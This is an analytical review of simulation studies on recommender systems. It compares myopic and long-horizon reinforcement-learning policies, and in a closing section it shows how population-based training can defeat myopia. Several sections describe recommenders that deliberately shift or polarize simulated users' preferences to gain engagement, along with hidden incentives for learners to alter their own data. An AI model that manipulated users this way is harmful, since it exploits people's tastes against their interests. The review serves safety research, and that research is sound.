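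The averages are over 1,000 simulated trajectories, with standard errors below 0.1, so sampling noise among users does not explain differences of this size. The standard errors do not account for variation between training runs, and Carroll and colleagues do not say how many times they trained each recommender.

### A penalty works better with foresight

The researchers had argued against relying on myopia in an earlier abstract, *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021). They wrote that myopic systems can still cause systematic undesirable shifts, and proposed making capable systems avoid those shifts explicitly instead of "artificially stifling" their capabilities.

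Their method subtracts the two distances from the reward. Write $r$ for engagement scored by current preferences, $r_0$ for the same choices scored by initial preferences and $r_{\text{nat}}$ for the score by natural preferences. With penalty weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, the reward at each step becomes

$$r-\nu_1(r-r_0)-\nu_2(r-r_{\text{nat}})=(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,r+\nu_1r_0+\nu_2r_{\text{nat}}.$$

The penalized reward is thus a weighted sum of three scores for the same choice. Carroll and colleagues weight them equally ($\nu_1=\nu_2=\tfrac13$). They regard the sum as a hedge, since nobody knows which version of the user should judge the recommendations.

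| Penalized policies | Myopic | Long-horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Scored by current preferences | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Scored by initial preferences | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Scored by natural preferences | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum of the three scores | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the sums were 9.69 for the myopic policy and 6.33 for the long-horizon one. The penalty therefore reversed the ranking, moving the long-horizon policy from the worst of the four to the best. Its distance from initial preferences fell from 7.57 to −0.93, and its distance from natural preferences fell from 8.58 to 0.71. The myopic policy's distances fell much less, from 3.72 to 2.59 for initial preferences and from 3.70 to 3.10 for natural preferences.

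The timing of the penalty explains this result. A slate shown at one step changes the user's taste at the next, and her new taste affects her choices, and so the penalty, at every later step. Myopic training counts the current penalty but gives a slate no credit for reducing later ones. Long-horizon training counts these later effects, which favors manipulation under the plain reward but favors preventing it under the penalized reward. Suppose one slate earns a penalized reward of 2.0 now and leaves the user with a taste that earns 1.2 at every later step, while another earns 1.8 now and at every later step. Myopic training picks the first slate. Over ten steps the first earns 12.8 and the second earns 18, so long-horizon training picks the second.

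Carroll and colleagues describe the penalized myopic policy's behaviour as "somewhat arbitrary". For example, adding the penalty raised the policy's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20, even though the penalty gives engagement less relative weight. This can happen because myopic training doesn't maximize total reward over an episode, so changing the reward at each step can accidentally shift users towards preferences that produce more engagement.

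The comparison of sums favors the penalized long-horizon policy, because it is the only one of the four trained to maximize almost exactly the quantity used to rank them. Its sum of 16.05 shows that PPO could optimize the penalized objective. Whether users are better off depends on whether the sum is a good measure of their interests, which the simulation can't establish. The negative distance from initial preferences gives some reason to doubt it, because it means that the items users chose suited their original tastes better than their present ones. The policy may have kept some users from changing in ways they otherwise would have.

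Making the long-horizon policy safer also reduced its engagement by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is below even the unpenalized myopic policy. The paper calls this loss slight, but a company that adopted long-horizon training to increase engagement would get less of it than if it had kept its old system.

### Learning the users from logged data

These results depend on access to the simulator's true rules. A real company sees slates and clicks but not the preferences behind them, and it can't responsibly deploy a manipulative recommender to measure the harm. Carroll and colleagues therefore tried to recover the users' dynamics from the kind of records a company would have.

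The simulated dataset contained 10,000 histories of ten steps each, with 7,500 used for training and 2,500 for validation. In half the histories, an earlier recommender picked a random slate at every step, usually one dominated by a single type of content. In the other half, it showed an even mix of content types 80% of the time and a random slate otherwise.

A neural network takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next taste. The choice rule combines this distribution with the next slate to predict what she will choose. Training adjusts the network to raise the predicted probability of the choice she actually made. The data don't include her true tastes, but the network has to represent something like them to predict choices well. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers have the recommender choose a slate, draw a simulated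 choice from the network's prediction, add both to the history and repeat. Averaging many runs gives the expected path of the user's preferences.

The method requires knowing the choice rule in advance. If a user's choices vary widely, her taste may be changing or she may be choosing carelessly, and the choices alone may not distinguish the two. Carroll and colleagues tested the effect of assuming the wrong rule by giving the network incorrect values of $\beta_c$ around the circle. Its estimates of preferences stayed close to those of exact inference with full knowledge of the dynamics. Larger errors in $\beta_c$ made the results worse, but they also made the network worse at predicting choices, which a company could observe in its own data.

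This test was fairly gentle because the wrong model kept the right formula and changed only how consistently users choose, and because the researchers used it only to test predictions of preferences and choices, not to train or score recommenders. The network also did somewhat worse at the harder task of estimating how particular users would have developed under the random recommender, and the penalty depends on estimates of that kind.

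For the cohort as a whole, the network reproduced the natural drift well, but the logs made this easier because half of them came from a recommender that mostly showed the same even mix. A long-horizon policy that steadily pushes people towards 270° produces histories much less like the logs, and the estimates for those histories were less accurate.

| Long-horizon policy | Actual sum of scores | Sum estimated by the learned model |
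|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the original simulated users | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalty, trained on the original simulated users | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained on the learned model | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty, trained on the learned model | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The learned model made the unpenalized policies look safer than they were. For the policy trained on the original users, it estimated a distance of 4.30 from initial preferences and 3.53 from natural preferences, when the actual distances were 7.57 and 8.58. A company that used the model to decide whether a shift was large enough to worry about could have approved this recommender.

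The learned model was more accurate about the policies' ranking than about the size of their scores. It correctly scored the penalized policy far above the unpenalized one in both pairs. Carroll and colleagues say that the relative ordering stayed the same. This is true within each pair but not across all four policies, because the two penalized policies swap places. The swap matters little, since their actual sums differ by only 0.53. More encouragingly, a recommender trained with the penalty entirely inside the learned model still scored 15.52 with the original users.

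The researchers did not publish estimated scores for the myopic policies, so readers cannot tell whether a model learned from logs would have correctly ranked the myopic recommender as safer than the unpenalized long-horizon one. If the model was more accurate about the myopic policy than the long-horizon one, an error as large as the one for natural preferences could hide the difference between them.

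### What the simulator built in

Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up that would bring out manipulation. Users' tastes can shift to 270°, where reward is permanently higher, and the recommender has good information about each user's current taste. Theory already predicts the long-horizon result under those conditions. The experiment adds evidence that an ordinary algorithm finds the manipulative strategy when its only reward is engagement.

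The size of the gap between the two policies is much less informative, because it depends on the heights of the two peaks, how strongly users extrapolate from a slate and where they start. If the cohort had started at 270°, both policies could have earned high engagement by leaving users there. Users in the simulator also can't refuse a slate or close the app, so a recommender that shows them things they dislike doesn't risk losing them. The researchers acknowledge that forcing users to choose is unrealistic and suggest adding an option to choose nothing. That option could reduce the engagement earned by slow manipulation if a refused slate earned none or if users who refused could leave.

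The myopic result depends on the simulator too. The simulated users drift towards predictable tastes on their own, and the cubing exaggerates a narrow slate's effect on their expectations. Under a myopic recommender, users with more stable tastes might barely shift, and users with a nearer attractor might shift as far as they would under a long-horizon recommender.

The paper has no sensitivity analysis for the horizon comparison, though one could have separated these influences. It reports no value of $\gamma$ between 0 and 0.99, no other starting cohort and no run with the peaks in $\beta_c$ levelled. Levelling the peaks would be the most useful of these changes, because it would make every taste about equally profitable and so test whether the incentive caused the long-horizon policy's extra shift. The runs would need little compute, since each training condition took less than 30 minutes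 on a laptop.

Real users would differ from the simulated ones in ways that levelling the peaks wouldn't address. Carroll and colleagues expect people's preferences to depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what they expect to see in the feed. They also point out that they use "preferences" to mean whatever drives a person's choice at a given moment, which may not be what that person wants in the long run.

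## Other recommender simulations, where the gap holds, shrinks or reverses

In the 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, the long-horizon recommender shifted its simulated users' preferences about twice as far as the myopic one did, in a simulator where one taste always yields more reward. Other researchers have simulated people who react against opposing views, tire of novelty or leave a service that bores them. Most of these studies trained only one kind of policy, but where the myopic policy is missing, readers can often infer from the simulator's rules what it would have done.

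### Long-horizon agents that move political opinions

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a news reader who has separate probabilities of clicking on left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. Their "strong left" reader clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each time a left-wing reader is shown a right-wing article, her probability of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, but the probability can't exceed 75%. Right-wing readers react to left-wing articles in the same way, becoming more likely to click on right-wing ones, and centrists don't react at all. The rule is a simplified version of a research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media polarized people further.

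The recommender makes 30 recommendations per reader. Its only inputs are how many articles from each source it has shown and how many the reader clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it at $\gamma=0.999$ with Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. They chose a version without neural networks because it provably converges to the optimal policy. A neural network might have converged to a safe policy even if a manipulative one had higher reward.

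The policy worked in three phases with each of the four partisan readers. For about the first quarter of the episode, it tested which side the reader was on. In the second quarter, it mostly showed her articles from the opposing side, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half, it showed her articles from her own side, which she now clicked on more often. It showed the centrist articles that fitted her initial preferences. The policy followed the same three phases with four new readers who were not used in training.

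Kasirzadeh and Evans did not train a myopic policy, but the rules of their simulation determine most of what one would do. Only articles from the opposing side change a reader's preferences, and those are the ones she is least likely to click. A policy with $\gamma=0$ that was given her side would therefore never show them, and her preferences would not shift. In practice, the policy would first have to learn her side. Averaged over the five training readers, every source has a 22% chance of a click, so the policy's first choice would be arbitrary and it would polarize some readers by accident.

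Deliberate polarization needs only a short horizon to increase total expected clicks. If the random factor averages 1.1, showing the strong left reader a right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks now and adds 0.04 to each later left-wing recommendation, so the total increases if at least eight further recommendations remain.

The paper compares the trained agent with a hand-written baseline that recommends at random for ten steps and then sticks with the source with the best click record. The baseline earned similar rewards, and Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the agent tampers even where safer policies do about as well. But ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side. With a factor of 1.1, those three would lift the strong left reader's click probability from 40% to more than 50%. The baseline's reward therefore reflects some accidental polarization,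 so it doesn't show how well a recommender would do without changing readers' preferences.

A better control in this simulator would be a second agent trained with the same horizon but with the polarization factor fixed at 1, so that its recommendations couldn't change users' preferences. This follows from the paper's definition of user tampering. Under that definition, an algorithm exploits user tampering if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

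Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis, built a richer political simulator. A user's belief $b$ and an article's bias $c$ both lie between −1 (left) and 1 (right). With $d=c-b$, the belief moves in proportion to

$$d(1-d^2).$$

An article less than 1 away from the user pulls her towards it, most strongly at a distance of about 0.58, while an article further away pushes her away. The size of the shift also depends on her engagement with the platform, which starts at zero and grows with each click, so a new user doesn't shift until she has clicked on something. Users who see too many articles they don't want lose satisfaction and may leave permanently.

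Sparr trained three deep Q-learning agents that differed in which clicks earned a reward, in episodes of up to 500 recommendations. He reports no discount factor and trained no myopic agent, but he also tested a random recommender and a hand-written one that explores for 25 steps and then always shows the category with the best click rate.

| Agent | Clicks that earned a reward | Click rate | Users who left |
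|---|---|---|---|
| Random | none (untrained) | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written | none (untrained) | 61% | 20% |
| Plain | all | 60% | 15% |
| Polarizing | far left and far right | 59% | 18% |
| Depolarizing | lean left, centre, lean right | 51% | 23% |

The polarizing agent drove users to beliefs of about −0.8 or 0.8. The plain agent moved them much less on average, gathering them around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the two peaks in the initial population. This contrasts with the heavy manipulation that Kasirzadeh and Evans found, although their agent also earned a reward for every click.

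The difference probably comes from how many more clicks a recommender gets from a user whose beliefs have changed. In Sparr's simulator, the chance of a click depends on the distance between the article and the user's belief, so a moderate who reads moderate articles clicks about as often as an extremist who reads extreme ones. This is close to the run with levelled peaks that Carroll and colleagues did not do, and the result fits the theory. The hand-written recommender squeezed users into seven narrow ranges of belief, one for each category of content, without planning ahead, so much of the narrowing does not require a long horizon.

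The polarizing agent was rewarded only for clicks on extreme articles, which gave it a reason to move people towards them. Myopic training on the same reward would favor extreme articles too, starting from the first step. Because the agent planned ahead, it instead showed moderately partisan users mild articles until their engagement had grown, and only then switched to extreme ones. It still lost nearly half of the users who started in the centre. Sparr regards the lower click rates and the risk of losing customers as a strong commercial argument against such agents, at least where users can leave.

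### Greedy recommenders also move people

A recommender can narrow people's tastes without any plan to do so. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang et al., 2019) studies this effect. In its user model, as described in *Adapting to Dynamic User Preferences in Recommendation Systems via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pantea, 2022), good experiences with the recommender raise a user's interest and bad ones lower it. Under such a rule, a myopic recommender shows the topic a user currently likes best, which makes her like it more and gives the recommender even more reason to show that topic again.

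*The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (2018) models a loop of this kind with one user and two possible positions, +1 and −1. The recommender uses the user's click history and doesn't plan. In typical runs, one position eventually makes up a clear majority of the recommendations. The user's confirmation bias, her tendency to click on what she already believes, is enough to start the process, because a few early clicks shift the next recommendations, which then shift her opinion.

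*Control Strategies for Recommendation Systems in Social Networks* (Sprenger, De Pasquale and colleagues, 2024) extends this model to many users and compares a greedy recommender with a far-sighted one. Opinions run from 0 to 1. At each step the recommender shows everyone the same position $u$, as a television channel does. Each user's next opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, the current opinions in her network and $u$. Engagement falls with the squared distance between the users' opinions and $u$.

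The greedy recommender shows the average of everyone's current opinion, which is the best choice for that step. The far-sighted recommender uses model predictive control. At each step, it plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first. It has an exact model of how opinions evolve, which no real recommender has. Each plan must end at the most engaging steady state, so the recommender is far-sighted even with a short planning window.

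With a single user, both recommenders simply match her initial opinion forever, and she doesn't move. The incentive to move people arises because one message has to suit several of them. The closed-form solutions given by Sprenger and colleagues become easy to read if the users don't influence one another. Let $o_i$ be user $i$'s initial opinion and $s_i$ her persuadability, so that under a constant message she settles at $s_iu+(1-s_i)o_i$. The two recommenders then settle on

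$$u_{\text{greedy}}=\frac{\sum_i(1-s_i)\,o_i}{\sum_i(1-s_i)},\qquad
u_{\text{far-sighted}}=\frac{\sum_i(1-s_i)^2\,o_i}{\sum_i(1-s_i)^2}.$$

Both recommenders give more weight to users who are hard to persuade, and squaring makes the far-sighted one do so more strongly. It sets its message closer to the stubborn users because the persuadable ones will move toward it. In an invented example, a stubborn user ($s=0.2$) starts at 0.9 and a persuadable one ($s=0.8$) starts at 0.1.

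| Recommender | Message | Stubborn user settles at | Persuadable user settles at | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.033 |
| Far-sighted | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.024 |

The far-sighted recommender moves the persuadable user about 18% further than the greedy one does, so most of her shift would remain if the operator stopped planning ahead. If the two users were equally persuadable, both recommenders would settle on the same message and the gap would disappear.

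Sprenger and colleagues report that the greedy method compares favorably with the predictive one at winning engagement, and they present a scenario in which their approaches can change opinions drastically. Their model has no attractor, because no opinion is inherently more profitable than another. Opinions shift because everyone is shown the same thing, which myopia does not prevent.

*Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) keeps the long horizon but changes the objective. Its recommender optimizes over an infinite horizon, with a reward for engagement and penalties for polarization and for moving users' opinions far from where they would have gone without it. Mariano and Frasca prove that the recommender keeps opinions stable if the weights on these terms meet certain conditions. If engagement has too much weight,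 the system can become unstable. As with the penalty that Carroll and colleagues tested, the recommender's safety depends on choosing the weights well.

### More clicks, fewer favorites

A single page can manipulate a user before her tastes have had time to change. Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a benchmark to detect this as well as slower shifts. Before a recommender runs, each simulated user sees every document alone on a page. The documents with the highest click probability under these conditions are her favorites. Zhu and colleagues then look for recommenders that raise the click rate, $C$, while lowering the share of clicks that go to favorites, $F$. They compare both numbers with $C_U$ and $F_U$, the values for a page ranked by the user's initial preferences:

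$$\text{ManiScore}=\exp\left(\max\left\{\frac{F_U-F}{F_U+F},0\right\}+\max\left\{\frac{C-C_U}{C+C_U},0\right\}\right).$$

The score is 1 if neither number has moved in the manipulative direction, and it can't exceed $e^2$, or about 7.4.

The simplest test uses a decoy. A traveller can take a slow, cheap option (time 0.8, price 0.2) or a fast, expensive one (time 0.1, price 0.8). When she judges each option on its own, she prefers the fast one because its time and price add up to less. When she sees several options together, she minimizes regret, the total amount by which an option is worse than the alternatives on each attribute. The slow option has a regret of 0.7 because it takes longer, and the fast one has 0.6 because it costs more, so she still prefers the fast one.

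A decoy with time 1.0 and price 0.4 is worse than the slow option on both counts, so adding it leaves the slow option's regret at 0.7. But the decoy is cheaper than the fast option, so the fast option's regret rises to 1.0 and the traveller now favors the slow one. Users in this simulator are also less likely to look at items lower on the page. Moving the slow option and the decoy to the top raised the click rate from 25.6% to 26.4% and cut the favorite's share of clicks from 50% to 24%.

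A larger test used a user model trained on search logs. A "greedy oracle" tried every ordering of five documents and chose the one with the most expected clicks on that page. Compared with ranking by initial preference, it raised the click rate from 19.6% to 23.2% and lowered the favorites' share from 84% to 55%, for a ManiScore of 1.38. The benchmark counts this as manipulation, even though the oracle is about as myopic as a recommender can be.

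Zhu and colleagues conclude from such results that recommenders can heavily manipulate "real users", but the clicks came from a model fitted to people's past behaviour. A search through every ordering will tend to pick orderings for which the model overestimates clicks, so the gain with real people could be smaller.

The benchmark also tests whether a myopic learner can learn a long-horizon policy's behavior from its data. In one simulator, users have interests in ten topics and see one document at a time for up to 20 rounds. They have limited time, and good documents use up less of it. The simulator is paired with two hand-written recommenders. One is a planner that estimates how many clicks a user would produce over the rest of the session if it kept recommending a given topic. The other recommends based only on the user's initial interests.

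Zhu and colleagues trained two neural networks on logs, half from each of these recommenders. Both networks learned only to predict the next click, but one also used the user's recent clicks as input. Preference shift here measures how much the user's ranked list of favorites changed over the session, from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common).

| Recommender | Click rate | Clicks on initial favorites | Preference shift |
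|---|---|---|---|
| Follows initial interests | 36.3% | 66.9% | 0.0024 |
| Click predictor without history | 37.3% | 52.8% | 0.0074 |
| Click predictor with history | 38.3% | 32.0% | 0.0140 |
| Planner | 38.6% | 28.0% | 0.0203 |

The predictor with history moved users 69% as far as the planner did, although its training never rewarded it for later clicks. This may be because the planner's logs contain many users whose preferences the planner had already shifted toward certain topics. A network trained on these logs could learn that those topics attract clicks and recommend them to users who don't yet prefer them.

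A second simulator, fitted to logs from a games company, gave a similar result. Even the recommender that followed initial preferences ended with a preference shift of 0.65, so the other policies are best judged by how far they exceeded that figure. A recommender trained with PPO to maximize clicks exceeded it by 0.124. Among the click predictors trained on the PPO recommender's logs, those using GRU networks came closest to PPO in click rate, and they exceeded 0.65 by 0.108 to 0.116. The PPO recommender may not have planned across rounds, because it received its reward at the end of each list of items.

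None of these experiments compares policies that differ only in their horizon. The recommender that follows initial interests doesn't account for the user's current interests, so it is more conservative than a myopic policy, and the planner didn't learn anything. Still, the results show a risk for a company that abandons long-horizon training. Training its new click predictor on the old system's logs may carry over part of the old policy.

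### When looking ahead helps the user

Users may have benefited from the planner's behaviour in the topic simulator. It led them to topics with higher-quality documents, and they stayed longer as a result. Its click rate was lower than the other hand-written recommender's for the first nine rounds and higher from the tenth. This is manipulation by the benchmark's definition because users left their initial favourites. Whether they were worse off depends on what "quality" represents. The planner resembles a good teacher if higher-quality documents are more useful, but not if they are just harder to stop reading.

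Pantea used a similar time budget to test whether reinforcement learning would find the better documents. He ran his simulation on RecSim, a platform for building artificial recommender settings. Each user has interests in 20 topics and starts with 500 units of time. She spends time on each document she chooses and gets a little back if its quality is high. Her interests change at random as she reads, with strong interests more likely to grow. The recommender shows her two documents at a time and earns a reward for her engagement.

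Pantea trained SlateQ, an algorithm that Ie, Jain and colleagues introduced in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.5$. The agent earned 9% to 14% more reward than random recommendations by matching topics to users' interests. But the average quality of its recommendations stayed between 0.67 and 0.68, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for random recommendations. He concludes that the agent behaved myopically with this moderate discount factor.

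This is because the time that a good document gives back extends the end of the session. An average document takes at most about five units of time, so a session lasts roughly 100 documents or more. With $\gamma=0.5$, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of $0.5^{100}$ early in the session, which is below $10^{-30}$. Raising $\gamma$ to 0.9 gives a weight of 0.00003, and even $\gamma=0.99$ gives 0.37. A policy can therefore meet the definition of long-horizon and still give almost no weight to the one delayed effect that matters in its environment.

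This explanation is unconfirmed, because Pantea tested no other value of $\gamma$ and used only three random seeds. Two of his other learning algorithms barely beat random recommendations, so some agents may not have learned much. He also didn't measure how far each policy moved users' interests, so his study offers some evidence about how far ahead an agent looks but none about how much it manipulates users.

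Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, built a simulation in which myopia clearly serves the user worse. The user's preferences never change, but new items are exciting for a while. If $v$ is an item's lasting value to the user, $n$ its novelty, $\delta$ the rate at which novelty fades and $c$ the speed at which engagement returns to the lasting value, then the engagement it earns on its $t$-th showing is

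$$f(t)=f(t-1)+n\delta^t-c\,(f(t)-v),\qquad f(0)=0.$$

As an invented example, let $\delta=c=0.5$ and compare a flashy item with $n=1.2$ and $v=0.25$ to a solid item with $n=0$ and $v=0.6$. On first showing, engagement is 0.48 for the flashy item and 0.2 for the solid one. A greedy recommender, which always repeats whichever item had higher engagement when last shown, stays with the flashy item. Engagement with the flashy item peaks at 0.61 and then falls towards 0.25, but the recommender never switches because this is always above the solid item's 0.2 from its only showing. If the recommender had kept showing the solid item, engagement would have risen towards 0.6.

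Lindner and colleagues compared this greedy rule with their own far-sighted algorithm, which chooses the item with the highest optimistic estimate of total engagement over all remaining steps. They also included a one-step version, which makes an optimistic estimate for the next showing only, so the two versions come close to a matched comparison of horizons. For many session lengths, they measured how far each algorithm fell short of the best possible sequence of recommendations, averaged over 30 random seeds. The far-sighted algorithm did much better than all the others in long sessions and worse in short ones.

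The two invented items follow the same pattern. Over eight showings, the flashy item earns a total of 3.74 and the solid item earns 3.65, but the solid item is ahead from the ninth showing onwards.

This result depends on an assumption opposite to the one Carroll and colleagues made. The formula pulls engagement towards the item's lasting value, so a recommender can increase long-run engagement only by serving the user better. The formula also has no term through which a recommendation could change her preferences, so a long-horizon policy can't manipulate her. This makes the simulator a good test of the harm from myopia, but it can't show whether foresight does harm.

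When an item's novelty wears off, only that item is affected. RecSim also has an environment where tempting items erode the user's long-term satisfaction and so reduce the return on later recommendations, as in the theoretical clickbait case.

### Assumptions that decide the comparison

These simulators differ in too many ways for an average gap to be meaningful. The table below instead shows how each assumption would change the gap if the others stayed the same. Some of the directions come from experiments and others from the simulators' rules. "Gap" means the extra preference shift under a long-horizon policy compared with a myopic one, except in the row on trust and novelty, which concerns how well users are served.

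Two of the assumptions are more about learning than incentives. Kasirzadeh and Evans avoided neural networks so that their agent would not miss the manipulative policy. Sparr suggests making clicks rarer and belief shifts smaller to find the point at which manipulation becomes too hard to learn.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Attractors: some tastes permanently earn more | Carroll and colleagues; Kasirzadeh and Evans | Widens the gap. It should almost close when all tastes pay alike, as they roughly do in Sparr's simulator. |
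| Tastes follow whatever the recommender shows | Jiang and colleagues; Sprenger and colleagues | Narrows the gap, because the myopic policy moves people too. |
| Trust or novelty decays | RecSim's satisfaction environment; Lindner and colleagues | Reverses the ranking in long sessions, because the myopic policy ignores the later loss. |
| Dissatisfied users can leave | Sparr | Narrows the gap if manipulation requires showing people things they dislike. |
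| Shifts are small or noisy | Proposed as a test by Sparr | Narrows the measured gap, because the long-horizon learner struggles to connect an action with its later reward. |
| The recommender can observe users' opinions or knows how they change | Carroll and colleagues; Sprenger and colleagues | Widens the gap where manipulation pays, because the best long-term plan is easier to find. |
| Content supply is better for some tastes | Zhu and colleagues | Widens the gap, because a planner gains by moving users to the better-supplied topics. |
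| Training data come from a manipulative recommender | Zhu and colleagues | Narrows the gap, because a one-step click predictor can copy the earlier policy. |
| The payoff arrives beyond the reach of $\gamma$ | Pantea | Narrows the gap, because the nominally long-horizon policy acts like a myopic one. |

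## Short-sighted learners inside an outer training loop

Pantea's agent had a discount factor of 0.5 but acted as if it looked only one step ahead. Krueger and colleagues found that the reverse is also possible, and a learner with $\gamma=0$ can give up reward now to get more later. In most of the experiments where this happened, the cause was an outer loop, a slower selection process wrapped around ordinary training. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had warned in an earlier workshop abstract, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that such a loop could give a learner a hidden incentive to change its own data.

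Outer loops are common because somebody has to choose learning rates and model versions. For example, a company runs an outer loop by hand when it trains several recommenders and keeps the one that gets the most clicks.

### Population-based training

The main outer loop in these experiments is population-based training (PBT), which trains many learners in parallel. Each learner trains for $T$ steps, a period called the interval. PBT then does the following:

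1. It measures the performance of every learner.
2. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters, which determine the policy, and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate.
3. It makes small random changes to the hyperparameters, and training resumes.

Many tuning methods adjust only the hyperparameters, so they affect a policy only by changing how it learns. PBT copies the policies themselves many times in a single run, so it can spread a behavior that the inner training discourages.

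### A wrong prediction that makes the next one easier

The simpler of the two unit tests built by Krueger and colleagues is a prediction task. At each step the learner predicts two random numbers, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and training penalizes its squared errors. Both numbers have mean zero, and $y_2$ always has variance 1. The variance of $y_1$ is normally $\sigma^2$, but drops to zero if the learner's previous prediction for $y_2$ was above 0.5.

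The best prediction at any single step is zero for both numbers. A learner that always predicts zero has an expected total squared error of $1+\sigma^2$ per step. If it instead predicts just over 0.5 for $y_2$, it adds about 0.25 to the current error and removes $\sigma^2$ from the next one. Its long-run error is about 1.25 per step, which is lower whenever $\sigma^2$ is above 0.25. A learner fails the test to the extent that it raises its current error in order to lower the next one.

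Learners trained with plain gradient descent passed the test, but they often failed when population-based training (PBT) selected among large populations of them using the error on the last step of each interval.

### A prisoner's dilemma against one's own last move

The reinforcement-learning test gives the agent two actions, cooperate and defect. The agent's reward depends on its current action and its previous action, but it cannot observe the previous one.

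| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting earns half a point more in both rows, so an agent with $\gamma=0$ should always defect. It then earns −1/2 at every step, while an agent that always cooperates earns 0. Giving up that half point to gain a full point at the next step is worthwhile only if $\gamma$ is above 0.5. An agent fails if it cooperates more often than it defects.

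The policy is a single number that sets the probability of defecting. The inner training sets $\gamma=0$ and uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it.

Without an outer loop, these agents almost never failed. Krueger and colleagues then ran PBT with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. PBT produced cooperation only with a large enough population and a short enough interval, and cooperation became more common as the population grew and the interval shrank. Short intervals give the outer loop more chances to counteract the inner training, and large populations are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for PBT to copy. They plot these results as curves and don't list a failure rate for each interval, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

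### Why selection favors cooperation

PBT produced cooperation even at $T=1$, when it ranks learners by one step of reward. A longer time window cannot explain that result. If a learner cooperates with probability $p_t$ at step $t$, its expected reward is

$$\mathbb E[r_t]=p_{t-1}-\tfrac12p_t-\tfrac12.$$

REINFORCE treats the previous move as fixed. Raising $p_t$ then lowers the expected reward at a rate of one half, so REINFORCE pushes towards defection. PBT compares whole learners, and a learner that tends to cooperate now probably also tended to cooperate one step ago. If $p_{t-1}=p_t=p$, the expected reward is $(p-1)/2$, which rises with $p$ at a rate of one half, so PBT tends to favour cooperation. The inner and outer loops therefore push in opposite directions on average, even though they use the same one-step reward.

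Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five agents that all cooperate and earn 0, with no inner training. One agent switches to defecting and earns 1/2, so PBT copies it over another agent. At the next step, the copy earns 1/2 because the last move in its environment was cooperation. The original defector has defected twice in a row and earns −1/2, so PBT overwrites it with the copy. They say the cycle then repeats, but the payoffs suggest otherwise. At the following step, both defectors earn −1/2 and the three cooperators earn 0, so PBT begins to replace the defectors. Unless another agent switches, defection dies out after reaching two of the five agents.

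Another experiment replaced PBT with a second REINFORCE loop that maximized total reward over the last $T$ steps, to test whether a longer window can also cause failure. This outer loop produced cooperation only when $T$ was greater than 1. An outer loop can therefore undo myopia either by adding up reward over several steps or by selecting learners whose past behavior has put them in a good position.

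### Q-learning can fail without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also tested Q-learning with $\gamma=0$, where the estimate for each action was the average reward it had earned so far. The agent acted at random 10% of the time and otherwise chose the action with the higher estimate. If its previous move were cooperation or defection equally often, the averages would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, and the agent would learn to defect.

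But the agent's own policy determines which previous moves are common. While the agent mostly cooperates, cooperation usually earns 0. Its occasional random defections usually earn 1/2, which raises the average for defecting. Once that average exceeds the average for cooperating, the agent starts to defect regularly. The first defection earns 1/2, but later ones mostly earn −1/2, so the average for defecting falls and the agent can return to cooperating. The estimate for each action reflects the reward that has accompanied it, which can differ from the reward it causes.

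Of 30 agents, 10 learned to cooperate most of the time, and their estimates for cooperating and defecting were both near −0.07. The other 20 learned to defect, with estimates of about −0.45 for defecting and −0.92 for cooperating. In three of the first five runs, the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. Cooperation, which counts as a failure here, persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000, but they have not proved that it would last forever.

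The experiment shows that $\gamma=0$ doesn't guarantee myopic behavior, but the one-in-three failure rate depended on a special setup and should not be taken as typical of Q-learning. The researchers gave each agent an artificial memory of earning −1/2 by defecting after a defection, and set the move before the first round to cooperation. Without this kind of start, every agent learned to defect.

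### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called context swapping. It runs $N$ learners in $N$ copies of the environment and moves every learner to a new copy after each step. At time $t$, learner $i$ acts in copy

$$j=(i+t)\bmod N.$$

If $N$ is larger than the PBT interval, no learner acts in the same copy twice before PBT makes its next selection. A learner that cooperates loses the half point, while the next learner in that copy gains the full point. PBT ranks the learners against one another, so cooperating lowers a learner's relative standing.

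Swapping reverses the outcome for the five agents. A lone defector keeps arriving in copies where the last move was cooperation, so it earns 1/2 each time. The cooperator that follows it into each copy earns −1, and PBT overwrites that cooperator with the defector, so defection spreads.

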